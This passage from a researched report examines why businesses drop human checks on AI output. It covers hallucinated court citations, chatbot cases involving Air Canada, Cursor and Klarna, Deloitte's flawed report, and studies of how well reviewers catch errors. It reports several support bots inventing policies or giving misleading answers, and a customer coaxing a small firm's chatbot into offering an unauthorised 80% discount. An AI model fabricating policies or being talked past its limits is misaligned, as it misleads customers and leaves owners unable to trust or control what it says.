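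He has also been adding cases more slowly, down from about 5.4 a day in the first five months of 2026 to 3.4 a day between 10 October and 23 November. That supports a real decline, though the pace also depends on how much time he spends looking. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the list was starting to feel like "a bit too much".

If the penalties had caused the decline, lawyers should have improved more than self-represented litigants, because they pay the large fines and risk their licences. But the difference is small: lawyers made up about 42% of the two groups in Pfefferkorn's October 2025 download and about 39% of the American cases added over the following year. Lawyers may also have been using AI for more of their briefs, in which case their error rate per AI-assisted brief could have fallen further than the count suggests.

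The largest monetary penalties have grown, but the share of cases that end in any monetary penalty seems to have fallen. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association in July, counted 524 American cases from 2025, of which 97 (19%) led to monetary sanctions, and 668 from 2026, of which 58 (9%) did. Some of the 2026 cases were still open and may yet end in a fine. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found in January that 19% of all listed cases had brought monetary penalties and 28% had brought warnings.

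Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. The Princeton test gives some reason for doubt, because GPT-5.1 invented more citations than some earlier models, but the test covered only free versions and predates the current models. Errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. An opponent can discover an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to find out that a filing misquotes or misrepresents it.

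That observation comes from *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the court fined a lawyer $2,500 for hallucinated citations and evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). The court said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit an error once someone has found it, which saves the court time, but it also reduces the penalty they risk by skipping the check.

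People who represent themselves in court file most of the AI-invented citations, and they rarely face large fines. Charlotin's page lists 50 decisions dated 19 to 29 May 2026, and 30 of them involved self-represented litigants. Only three of those 30 had to pay anything, and the largest amount was $1,000.

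## What happens when a chatbot answers customers and nobody checks?

Having staff approve each reply in a live chat keeps customers waiting and uses up most of the staff time that the chatbot was meant to save. A business that still wants to save that time has to use other safeguards, such as limiting what the bot may say or grant, passing some chats to a person (escalation), and reading a sample of finished chats.

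### What each safeguard costs

Suppose the nursery gets 500 customer chats a month. The assistant takes four minutes to answer each one, which costs $1,000 a month at $30 an hour. A chatbot that answers them all for $50 a month saves $950. The table shows how much of that the nursery keeps if it adds one safeguard.

| Safeguard | Staff time a month | Cost | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $950 |
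| A person approves every reply | 25 hours | $750 | $200 |
| The bot answers only simple questions | 13 hours 20 minutes | $400 | $550 |
| The bot passes on 80 risky chats | 6 hours 40 minutes | $200 | $750 |
| A person reads 50 old chats | 2 hours 30 minutes | $75 | $875 |

Approving a reply takes three minutes because the assistant still has to read the question and look up the answer, so the bot saves him only the typing. A customer who writes at midnight also has to wait until morning.

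In the third row, the bot may discuss only opening hours, deliveries and orders, which make up 60% of the chats, and the assistant answers the rest. Limiting what the bot can grant is much cheaper. If the nursery's checkout software rejects any discount above 10%, the bot can't give away more than that, even if a customer talks it into offering more, and nobody has to read the chat.

The nursery escalates chats that mention pets, children or refunds, and those in which the customer asks for a person. Each one takes the assistant five minutes because he must first read what the bot has told the customer. A broader rule would catch more of the dangerous questions but also send him more harmless ones. The owner could spend less on his time by making a person harder to reach. Customers would then spend longer in the chat or give up, and their wasted time wouldn't appear in her accounts.

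Reading old chats is cheap, but if five of the 500 contain a serious mistake, the assistant has only about a 41% chance of seeing one by reading 50 at random. He would do better to read the chats where the bot discussed money or safety.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, issued a widely cited ruling on a chatbot's mistake in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

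Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after the trip.

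Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee explained whether customers could claim it afterwards. A good escalation rule would have connected Moffatt to a person, but Moffatt spoke to one and still didn't learn that the bot was wrong. An employee who hasn't seen the chat has no particular reason to correct it.

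Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. Air Canada still refused the refund. It later said it had offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt hadn't accepted.

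Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers described this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that summaries of the case often attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. The airline also relied on its tariff, the terms of its contract with passengers, but didn't supply a copy of the relevant part.

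Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and breached it by not taking reasonable care to make the bot accurate. The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, which couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or check one part against the other. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price.

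He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Two C$10 errors in his addition seem to have made the damages C$20 too low. Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court, but still takes the case as a reminder that companies are liable for what their AI tools do.

#### Would reading the chats have cost less?

A reviewer who earns C$30 an hour and spends three minutes on each chat costs C$1.50 per chat, so the C$812.02 awarded to Moffatt would cover about 541 chats. If fewer than one chat in 541 led to an award like his, reading every chat would cost the airline more than paying the awards. The real rate is probably far lower, since few customers would keep a screenshot and pursue a claim for 15 months.

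The mistake cost Air Canada even less than C$812.02. The damages were the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the fares the bot had led Moffatt to expect, so the airline was mostly returning money it had collected because of the error. If another customer had received the same wrong answer and given up after the first refusal, the airline would have kept the extra money. By the break-even rule, these sums alone give it almost no reason to read its chats. Bad publicity may have cost it more, but nobody has estimated how much.

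Checking the answer would have been much cheaper. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply may have been fixed text that an employee wrote. If so, someone could have checked it against the policy page in a few minutes, and that one check would have protected every later customer until the policy changed. A generative bot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single check protects fewer people.

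*AI Gone Wild*, a guide to the case by the law firm Manatt, recommends keeping the bot's information current, defining its limits, and having a procedure for handling answers that conflict with company policy. Such a procedure could have helped Air Canada in February 2023, when one of its employees saw the conflict. Honouring the bot's answer then would have cost about C$650 and avoided a hearing and a published decision.

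### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025 an AI support bot for Cursor, a coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, invented a policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes customers who were logged out when they switched devices. When they emailed support, the bot, under the name "Sam", replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the invented policy limited each subscription to one device.

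A customer posted about the reply on Hacker News and Reddit, where many programmers saw it. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, apologized and wrote that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. The logouts seem to have come from a timing fault that affected slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

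The bot's mistake therefore also hid a software fault. Customers' emails about being logged out were bug reports, and a support worker who received several in a week might have passed them to an engineer. The bot's answer gave customers a reason to stop asking. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that an invented policy looks real to customers when it comes through the company's own support channel.

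Cursor fixed the fault, refunded the developer who reported it, and began labelling AI replies to support emails. Truell wrote that the company used AI-assisted responses as "the first filter" for these emails. None of the announced changes required a person to approve a reply before it went out. The label addresses one of the complaints, that customers thought Sam was human, and it may lead some of them to question an odd answer. But a customer who doubts a login policy can't easily check it without asking someone at the company.

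Melanie Warrick, another customer and the co-founder of a health start-up, told Goldman that she had reported a different fault and several times received the same canned reply, which she thought AI had probably written. She stopped using Cursor's agent because chasing a fix was too disruptive. A rule escalating her second or third message to a person would have required a few minutes of staff time.

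Nobody has published how many customers cancelled Cursor. If a subscription brings in $20 a month, losing 100 customers would cost $24,000 over a year, enough to pay someone to review 16,000 replies for three minutes each. Cursor's customers could leave at once and warn one another online, whereas Moffatt had already paid and flown. The same kind of error can therefore cost a subscription business much more than it costs an airline.

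Cursor had about $100 million in annual revenue at the time, so it could presumably have afforded more support staff. It has since automated much of the support for its own employees. Truell said an AI system handled 80% of their tickets, according to *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025). An employee who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague, so that figure doesn't show whether a bot is ready to answer customers alone.

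### Klarna's chatbot and its human agents

News coverage focuses on failures like these rather than the many chats that go well. Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for "buy now, pay later" loans, has published figures that suggest automated customer service can work on a large scale.

Klarna's AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to a February 2024 announcement carried by FF News in *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would be worth $40 million a year. The company also said that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, that they were as satisfied as those who dealt with people, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

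These figures also show that the saving leaves little time to check each chat. If the first month was typical, the assistant would handle 27.6 million chats a year and gain Klarna about $1.45 on each. Seven hundred agents working 2,000 hours a year would have about three minutes per chat, so spending three minutes reviewing every chat would use up all the labour the assistant saved. Reviewing 1% of the chats at that pace would take only seven people.

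Satisfaction scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because a customer may be pleased with a wrong answer. Moffatt might well have rated Air Canada's chatbot highly on 11 November, before he learned its answer was wrong. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since people who get a wrong answer often come back, though some give up instead.

#### From a hiring freeze to "always a human"

Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it built up its AI systems. In late 2024, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's earnings, and said he did so to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs (Fortune, 2024).

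Siemiatkowski sounded different in May 2025. In a Bloomberg interview, republished in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He now wanted to invest in human support, partly for the sake of the brand. Klarna had to make clear to customers that there would "be always a human if you want", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. A month earlier, a security executive had told Goldman that Klarna changed course after complaints about hallucinations, but Siemiatkowski spoke about quality in general.

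Chief executives rarely say that cost had too much influence on how their company organized its service. This one had less reason to make that up than a lawyer has to make up an excuse for a judge, although the admission also helped him advertise a better service.

The return to hiring was small. Klarna was testing a scheme in which people would log in and work remotely, which Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup". Only two had started work, according to Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers. It now wants some of them back*. He hoped such workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna's contractors employed. Klarna had therefore never left its customers entirely to a bot, since thousands of people were still answering them when the press reported that it was bringing people back.

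A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski soon clarified that the company was not abandoning AI in customer service.

Klarna's later results support him. Its customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, while satisfaction held steady, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. The assistant launched about halfway through that period, so it may not account for the whole fall. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive also quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Both views could be right,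 because a company can automate most of its chats profitably and still cut too much human support for the difficult ones.

All of these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public for much of this time and wanted to look efficient. They don't include an error rate, so they can't show how many customers got a wrong answer and believed it.

#### How Klarna staffs its service in 2026

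Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which its board signed in February 2026, describes a service that still combines an AI assistant with outsourced agents. Customers can start with the assistant at any hour, in more than 35 languages. If it can't solve the problem, they can ask for a human agent or a callback. Moffatt would have had no reason to ask for either, because the bot's answer looked complete.

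Klarna also looks for problems afterwards. It surveys customers after phone calls and chats, asking whether the contact solved their problem and how satisfied they were. It records every complaint, classifies the cause and looks for trends each month. It aims to settle the vast majority of complaints within seven days, and high-priority ones within 72 hours. Managers review the contractors' results every week and visit their sites at least once a year.

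A small business can't copy all of this, but recording the cause of each complaint takes little time. If the nursery receives 15 complaints a month and the assistant spends ten minutes on each, this costs $75, as much as reading 50 random chats. Complaints are more likely than random chats to involve an error, but they leave out customers who haven't yet noticed one, so the nursery would gain from reviewing both.

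Klarna's headcount is a poor measure of how many people answer its customers because it excludes outsourced agents. Klarna reported in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022, and Siemiatkowski expects it to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, according to Fortune (2026). If Klarna moved a support job to a contractor, its headcount would fall even though a person still did the work.

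### Bots that can give discounts or make purchases

A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead a customer, but one connected to a shop's other systems can also spend the owner's money. In February 2026 a post on Reddit's UK legal advice forum, retold in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, described a small British business whose chatbot had offered a customer 80% off. The customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the bot to create a discount and keep increasing it, until it produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer placed an order of more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and put the code in the comments.

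The business cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code wasn't valid. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, honouring the offer would have cost the business £6,400, far more than Air Canada had to pay Moffatt. The only source is a social media post, so the details may be wrong, but the mechanism is easy to understand.

The bot could promise a discount but couldn't grant one. That limit protected the business from an automatic loss without anyone reading the chat, but the promise still left the owner with a dispute and a large order to cancel. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally have to honor what their chatbots promise, because customers can't tell which promises the business has authorized. Hinojosa also accepts that this customer's conduct made the case easier to resolve. Someone who has spent an hour pushing a bot to an 80% discount has less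 reason to believe the offer than someone who asks one question about a bereavement fare.

An escalation rule could have ended the conversation much earlier by having the bot pass the customer to the owner at the first request for a discount. The owner could have refused in a minute or two. With one such request a day, that would take no more than an hour a month. It would take longer if the owner wanted to haggle, or if customers learned that asking for a discount is the quickest way to reach a person.

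Larger companies are now giving their assistants more to do. On 17 November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for an assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage. It can handle returns, make bookings and buy products, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). A mistake by such a system may become an order or a payment before anyone has read it. Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara sells tools to reduce hallucinations, told Goldman in 2025 that businesses like the prospect of saving labour but are "extremely worried" about a hallucination combined with a destructive action.

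A small business can prevent some of these mistakes without paying a reviewer. If the nursery's bot takes bookings for a pruning class, the booking software can reject bookings for a full date, and the customer can confirm the day and price before paying. Refund mistakes are harder to catch, because a customer has no reason to object to a refund that is too large. The owner could let the bot refund up to $25 and approve anything above that herself. If she gets ten larger requests a month and spends three minutes on each, her time costs $15 at the assistant's wage. Mistakes of up to $25 could still add up, so she would also need a daily limit on the bot's total refunds.

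## How far is cost the cause?

Cost can lead a business to remove a check in two ways. The business may lack the money or staff time for it, or it may have both but expect the check to cost more than it saves. The operator of the Halloween listings site was probably in the second position, because he was already paying people to rework AI drafts. Comparing poor firms with rich ones can show whether a shortage of money is the reason, but it reveals little about the second reason, because rich firms can also expect a check to cost more than it saves.

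### What would count as evidence?

If firms drop review because they are short of money, poorer firms should check less than richer firms that use the same tools for the same work. The available surveys compare firms by size, which is only a rough guide to how much money they have, and don't match them by tool or task.

If cost is the cause, review should also fall after a budget cut. The closest case is Brown Brothers Media, which laid off writers and then published AI text that apparently nobody had read, but there are no figures on how much checking its sites did before and after the layoffs. Staff cuts like these may be uncommon among small firms. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* reports a late-2024 survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. Generative AI had no effect on staffing needs at 83% of them and reduced those needs at 9%, which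 suggests that many small firms without a reviewer never had one.

The most direct evidence that cost is the cause would be a business saying, before anything went wrong, that it couldn't afford to check. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes interviews with 100 businesses, a few of which said that nobody oversaw their AI output. These businesses tended to use AI rarely or have started recently, and they said they didn't feel they needed to check. "There is no oversight required," said someone at a large business that used ChatGPT to save time. None of the published answers mentions the cost of checking, but the interviewers asked how businesses kept oversight, not why they went without it.

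Melissa Bell's approval of King's supplements at the Sun-Times is the closest thing to such a statement in the known incidents. Months before the fake books appeared, she put revenue first. But she was deciding whether to keep buying the supplements, and doesn't seem to have considered and rejected paying an editor to read them.

### How much do firms say they check?

DSIT's study also has the most useful breakdown by size. Its researchers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five staff between February and May 2025 and found 700 that used AI. When asked how much human oversight they applied to AI outputs or decisions, 67% of these firms reported significant input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

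At least some checking took place at 87% of micro businesses (five to nine staff), 87% of large businesses and 77% of mid-sized ones. If a shortage of money were the main reason for skipping review, the smallest firms should have been the least likely to check. Perhaps the person who asks for the text in a very small firm usually reads it as well.

The question was broad, though. "Input or checking" could include shortening a paragraph, which the European Commission wouldn't count as review. The researchers also spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know how colleagues use ChatGPT.

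McKinsey's *The state of AI* reports a much lower figure, but its survey question was stricter. The July 2024 online survey covered 1,491 people in 101 countries, 42% of them at organizations with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Among those whose organizations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all AI-generated content before use. A similar share said employees checked 20% or less. The two results are compatible, because a firm that reviews 90% of its outputs would count as a heavy checker in the British survey but fall outside McKinsey's top category.

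Larger organizations in McKinsey's survey were much more likely than others to be managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, but no more likely to be addressing inaccuracy. Having more money evidently doesn't lead a firm to spend it on accuracy.

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) and found that operating costs had limited AI use at about one organization in five, with little difference by size. Those are the costs of running AI, not of paying reviewers. A firm that uses less AI because of its price also has less AI output to check.

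Larger organizations did score higher than smaller ones in an Australian survey of responsible AI practices. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the Australian government, surveyed 418 people online who make decisions about AI at organizations with at least 20 staff, and scored each organization out of 100 on 45 practices. Firms with 20 to 99 staff averaged 40 and large ones 47, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool*. About 22% of the smallest firms and 15% of those with 1,000 or more staff fell into the weakest of four groups, as calculated from Fifth Quadrant's percentages.

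That gap doesn't necessarily mean that small firms read less of their output. The 45 practices include having an AI risk committee, which a firm of 20 people can reasonably do without. The index also gives a reason to distrust firms' self-reports, since 58% of organizations were confident about their human oversight but only 23% were implementing the relevant practices.

Employees describe less checking than managers do. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work rely on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. In the Australian results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), the figure was 57%,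 and 59% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These headline figures don't distinguish between people who did these things once and people who do them regularly, but they are still hard to reconcile with the 2% of British firms that reported no checking, unless managers often don't know what their staff do.

Small firms do spend time on review. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, cites research by the technology site Tech.co in which small and mid-sized businesses spent 26% of their AI time reworking output, including fact-checking. The firms that reworked the most also reported the largest productivity gains, perhaps because they used AI more. TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI-related changes to roles and workload* describes a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey of 1,070 small-business employees. Among those who gained time or quality from AI, 43% used the gain for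 learning or review. Only 6% of the AI users automated work with minimal human involvement, according to InBusiness PHX's *Employees Are Exploring AI Tools on Their Own*.

Together, the surveys give little support to the idea that small firms check less because they are short of money. They can't test whether firms skip checks that would cost more than the errors they prevent, because none included questions about either cost.

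### Deloitte's A$439,000 report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, about US$290,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and attributed words to a Federal Court judgment that don't appear in it.

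A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, whose enquiry appears in emails released by the department (DEWR). On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of the sources. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that in early October the department quietly posted a corrected version without more than a dozen of the original references and footnotes. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

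Deloitte (2025) explained what had happened in a letter to Australia's finance department on 2 September. After finishing the review, the team used AI tools for what the letter calls publishing tasks. They gave a tool their source list and draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in the house style. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Everyone on the team had been trained on the limits of AI and on checking output against the sources. By this account, staff did check the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

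Six weeks later the firm's chief executive gave a less favorable account, accepting in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if someone looked over the citations but skipped the full check that the firm's rules required, which would have made the review too superficial to work.

Deloitte could easily have afforded the full check. If the report had 150 references and a consultant billing A$300 an hour needed two minutes to look up each one, checking them all would have taken five hours and cost A$1,500, about 0.3% of the contract. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) says the firm planned to invest $3 billion in generative AI by the 2030 financial year.

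The letter suggests that the team may not have expected the tool to invent sources, since they had supplied the sources themselves and completing citations looks like clerical work. That is a simpler explanation than a tight budget, though a rich firm can still put a project team on one, and Deloitte hasn't published the hours it allowed for final checks. The case shows that money and training together don't guarantee human review, although a single case can't rule out that money makes a difference.

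### Other reasons people don't check

Ignorance of hallucination is a weaker explanation for the removal of human review than it was in 2023. For *Navigating Generative AI*, Cassidy and Chen (2025) interviewed 14 people in the summer of 2024, mostly from small businesses and non-profits in Ontario. Most had no formal training and little guidance from their employers, and the free version of ChatGPT was the most common tool. They still knew it made mistakes, and one said its output was "never a finished product". These were early adopters, who may know more than someone trying a chatbot for the first time.

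People can know that AI makes mistakes and still trust the answer in front of them. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, told Accounting Today's *Humans* that the most common error he sees is a small hallucination that someone pastes into their work without reviewing it. He put this at "95% of errors I've seen", though that is his impression rather than a count. He also said that people go too fast, so his account suggests that haste is a cause as well as overtrust.

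Overtrust in AI can make a check seem too expensive. Suppose 10% of the nursery's pages contain a serious error, so a $20 check is worth $24 to the owner. If she thinks the error rate is 1%, she values the check at $2.40 and skips it. She would describe this as saving money, but telling her the true error rate would be enough to change her decision. A discount would work only if it brought the price below $2.40. The British firms that saw no need for oversight may also have underestimated their AI's error rate, or they may have used AI only for tasks where errors hardly matter.

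Some people lack the skills to review AI output. In the OECD survey, a third or fewer of the firms using generative AI were training staff or setting internal guidelines. Among users that had experienced a skill gap, 39% said AI had helped them compensate for it. If a florist uses AI to write a page in German because nobody in the shop knows German, nobody there can review it. The shop could solve this by hiring a translator, so a lack of skills is partly a matter of cost. Cost doesn't explain a lack of guidelines, because an owner can write a one-page rule in an afternoon.

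Managers can also push staff to use AI without giving them time to check its output. One of the "best practices" Tinkoff and colleagues list is to make AI use a factor in performance reviews. They also found that 47% of midlevel managers and individual contributors had experienced at least one AI-related strain, such as pressure to take on more work or being overwhelmed by the volume of output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The survey doesn't link these strains to skipped checks. The demand for AI may itself come from a wish to save money. Only 12% of DSIT's current and prospective users gave cost reduction as a reason for adopting or expanding AI, but 65% gave efficiency or productivity, which often means getting more work from the same payroll.

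Spending more money can't always extend a deadline. A Halloween parade listing is useless after Halloween, and a lawyer can't buy three more days from a court. A lawyer with more money could hire help, but someone new would need time to learn the case. Deloitte's team used AI at the end of its project, when time is often short, though Deloitte didn't blame a deadline in either of its letters.

### What the incident record leaves out

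The known incidents all involve errors that somebody noticed and publicized. Deloitte's invented references came to light because an academic who knew the field read the report. A reader without that knowledge would probably have missed them.

Most errors seem to stay inside the business or between the business and its clients. Hunter's *Unverified AI Output Is Creating Financial & Reputational Risk* describes a January 2026 survey of 1,146 American managers by Resume.org, a company that helps people write résumés. In the past year, 70% of them, or about 800 managers, had seen a direct report make at least one AI-related mistake. Clients were affected in 40% of responses. Even if that means 40% of only the managers who had seen a mistake, about 320 knew of an error that affected a client. By comparison, Damien Charlotin's worldwide list of court cases, the fullest record for any of these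 trades, had only 2,334 entries after more than three years.

Errors that a reviewer catches don't become incidents. Accounting Today describes an AI purchasing system at a medical organization that confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases. A person spotted the mistake before the order went through. A record of incidents can't show how often review works, or how many firms skip it for years without harm. If 100 small publishers check nothing and two publicly embarrass themselves, the record leaves out the other 98 and whatever they saved by skipping review.

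Coverage also favors odd stories and famous names. Reporters will write about tourists looking for hot springs that don't exist, but not about a café that posted the wrong opening hours. Invented footnotes from an unknown consultant would probably have got much less attention than Deloitte's. Coverage can also distort the apparent causes. Scott Hennessey and Nazir Ali gave interviews about running small websites, while King Features said little about its staffing. Cost pressure may therefore appear more often in stories about small firms partly because their owners talk to reporters.

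Small firms would account for most recorded incidents even if size had no effect on review. The OECD counts over 99% of companies in its member countries as small or medium-sized. In June 2026, 28% of UK businesses with up to nine employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more, according to the UK's statistics office (ONS). At those rates, a group of 990 smaller firms and 10 large ones would include about 277 smaller AI users and five large ones. If each had the same chance of an incident, the smaller firms would account for 98% of incidents. The true share should be lower because a large firm publishes more. The same imbalance in numbers affects the finding that 90% of the law practices caught with invented citations had 25 or fewer lawyers.

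### How much does cost explain in each sector?

In this table, "strong" means cost probably explains most of the missing checks, "moderate" means it explains some of them, and "weak" means other causes explain more of them than cost does.

| Sector | Shortage of money or staff | Check not worth its price to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Events and tours | Weak | Moderate |
| Publishing | Moderate | Moderate |
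| Court filings by lawyers | Weak for looking up cases, moderate for reading them | Weak for looking up cases, moderate for reading them |
| Customer service | Weak | Strong for approving every reply |

The grades for events and tours rest on three cases. Hennessey's limited budget may explain why he had no deputy, but he said the check was missed because of his trip. In Glasgow, the organizer could have read the script in half an hour of their own time. The moderate grade comes from Dublin, where a false listing could earn as much from advertising as a true one. One set of accounts from any of these businesses could change the grades.

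The evidence is better for publishing, because Bell described her reasons in writing and Brown Brothers Media chose to replace its writers. No grade is higher than moderate, because misplaced trust in King explains the Sun-Times case better than the cost of checking does, and cost explains little when an impostor deceives an editor.

When lawyers don't look up the cases an AI tool cites, ignorance and too much trust in the tool explain it better than the small cost of the lookup. Money and time matter more in explaining why they don't read the cases. The table leaves out people who represent themselves, because they never had a reviewer to remove.

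Customer service is the only area where the evidence for cost as the cause is graded strong, because approving every reply would use up most of what a chatbot saves. The grade doesn't apply to fixed answers about company policy, which need checking only when the policy changes. For small shops, it is based almost entirely on cost calculations, since the only small-business case is a story from Reddit.

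## Which checks can a small operator afford, and do they catch errors?

The nursery's owner valued a check at $12 by assuming that her assistant catches 80% of serious errors. In experiments, people reviewing AI output caught between about a third and just over four-fifths of errors. Most of these experiments involved doctors or paid online workers rather than small businesses, but they give some idea of when reading a draft is worth the time.

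### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas numbers against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a number presented as AI output, but the researchers had chosen the numbers themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and 77% of the numbers from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though the rules appeared on every screen.

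Participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly differed from the other half's. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, so a firm with two partners might give the checking to whichever of them trusts the tool less.

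Doctors did much worse with drafted messages. In a 2025 study, primary care doctors reviewing AI-written replies to patients missed two-thirds of the erroneous ones on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that they submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

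Automation bias probably explains part of this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Training does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%, while those given suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

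Other experts resisted wrong advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 readings that pathologists made with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120, but the researchers counted only 12 harmful cases of a pathologist adopting its error. The AI also helped pathologists correct 477 wrong diagnoses. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. They gave up a correct view for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher than 7% when the AI was wrong.

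*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one explanation for the mixed results. Nine of the studies it reviews found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers on subjects they had no stake in. But the doctors who missed two-thirds of the bad replies were also experts doing a familiar task. They may have done worse than pathologists because a pathologist can see the tissue, while someone reading a drafted reply has to look elsewhere for the facts. A small business owner reading a drafted blog post also has to look elsewhere.

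### Why a nominal reviewer adds cost but little safety

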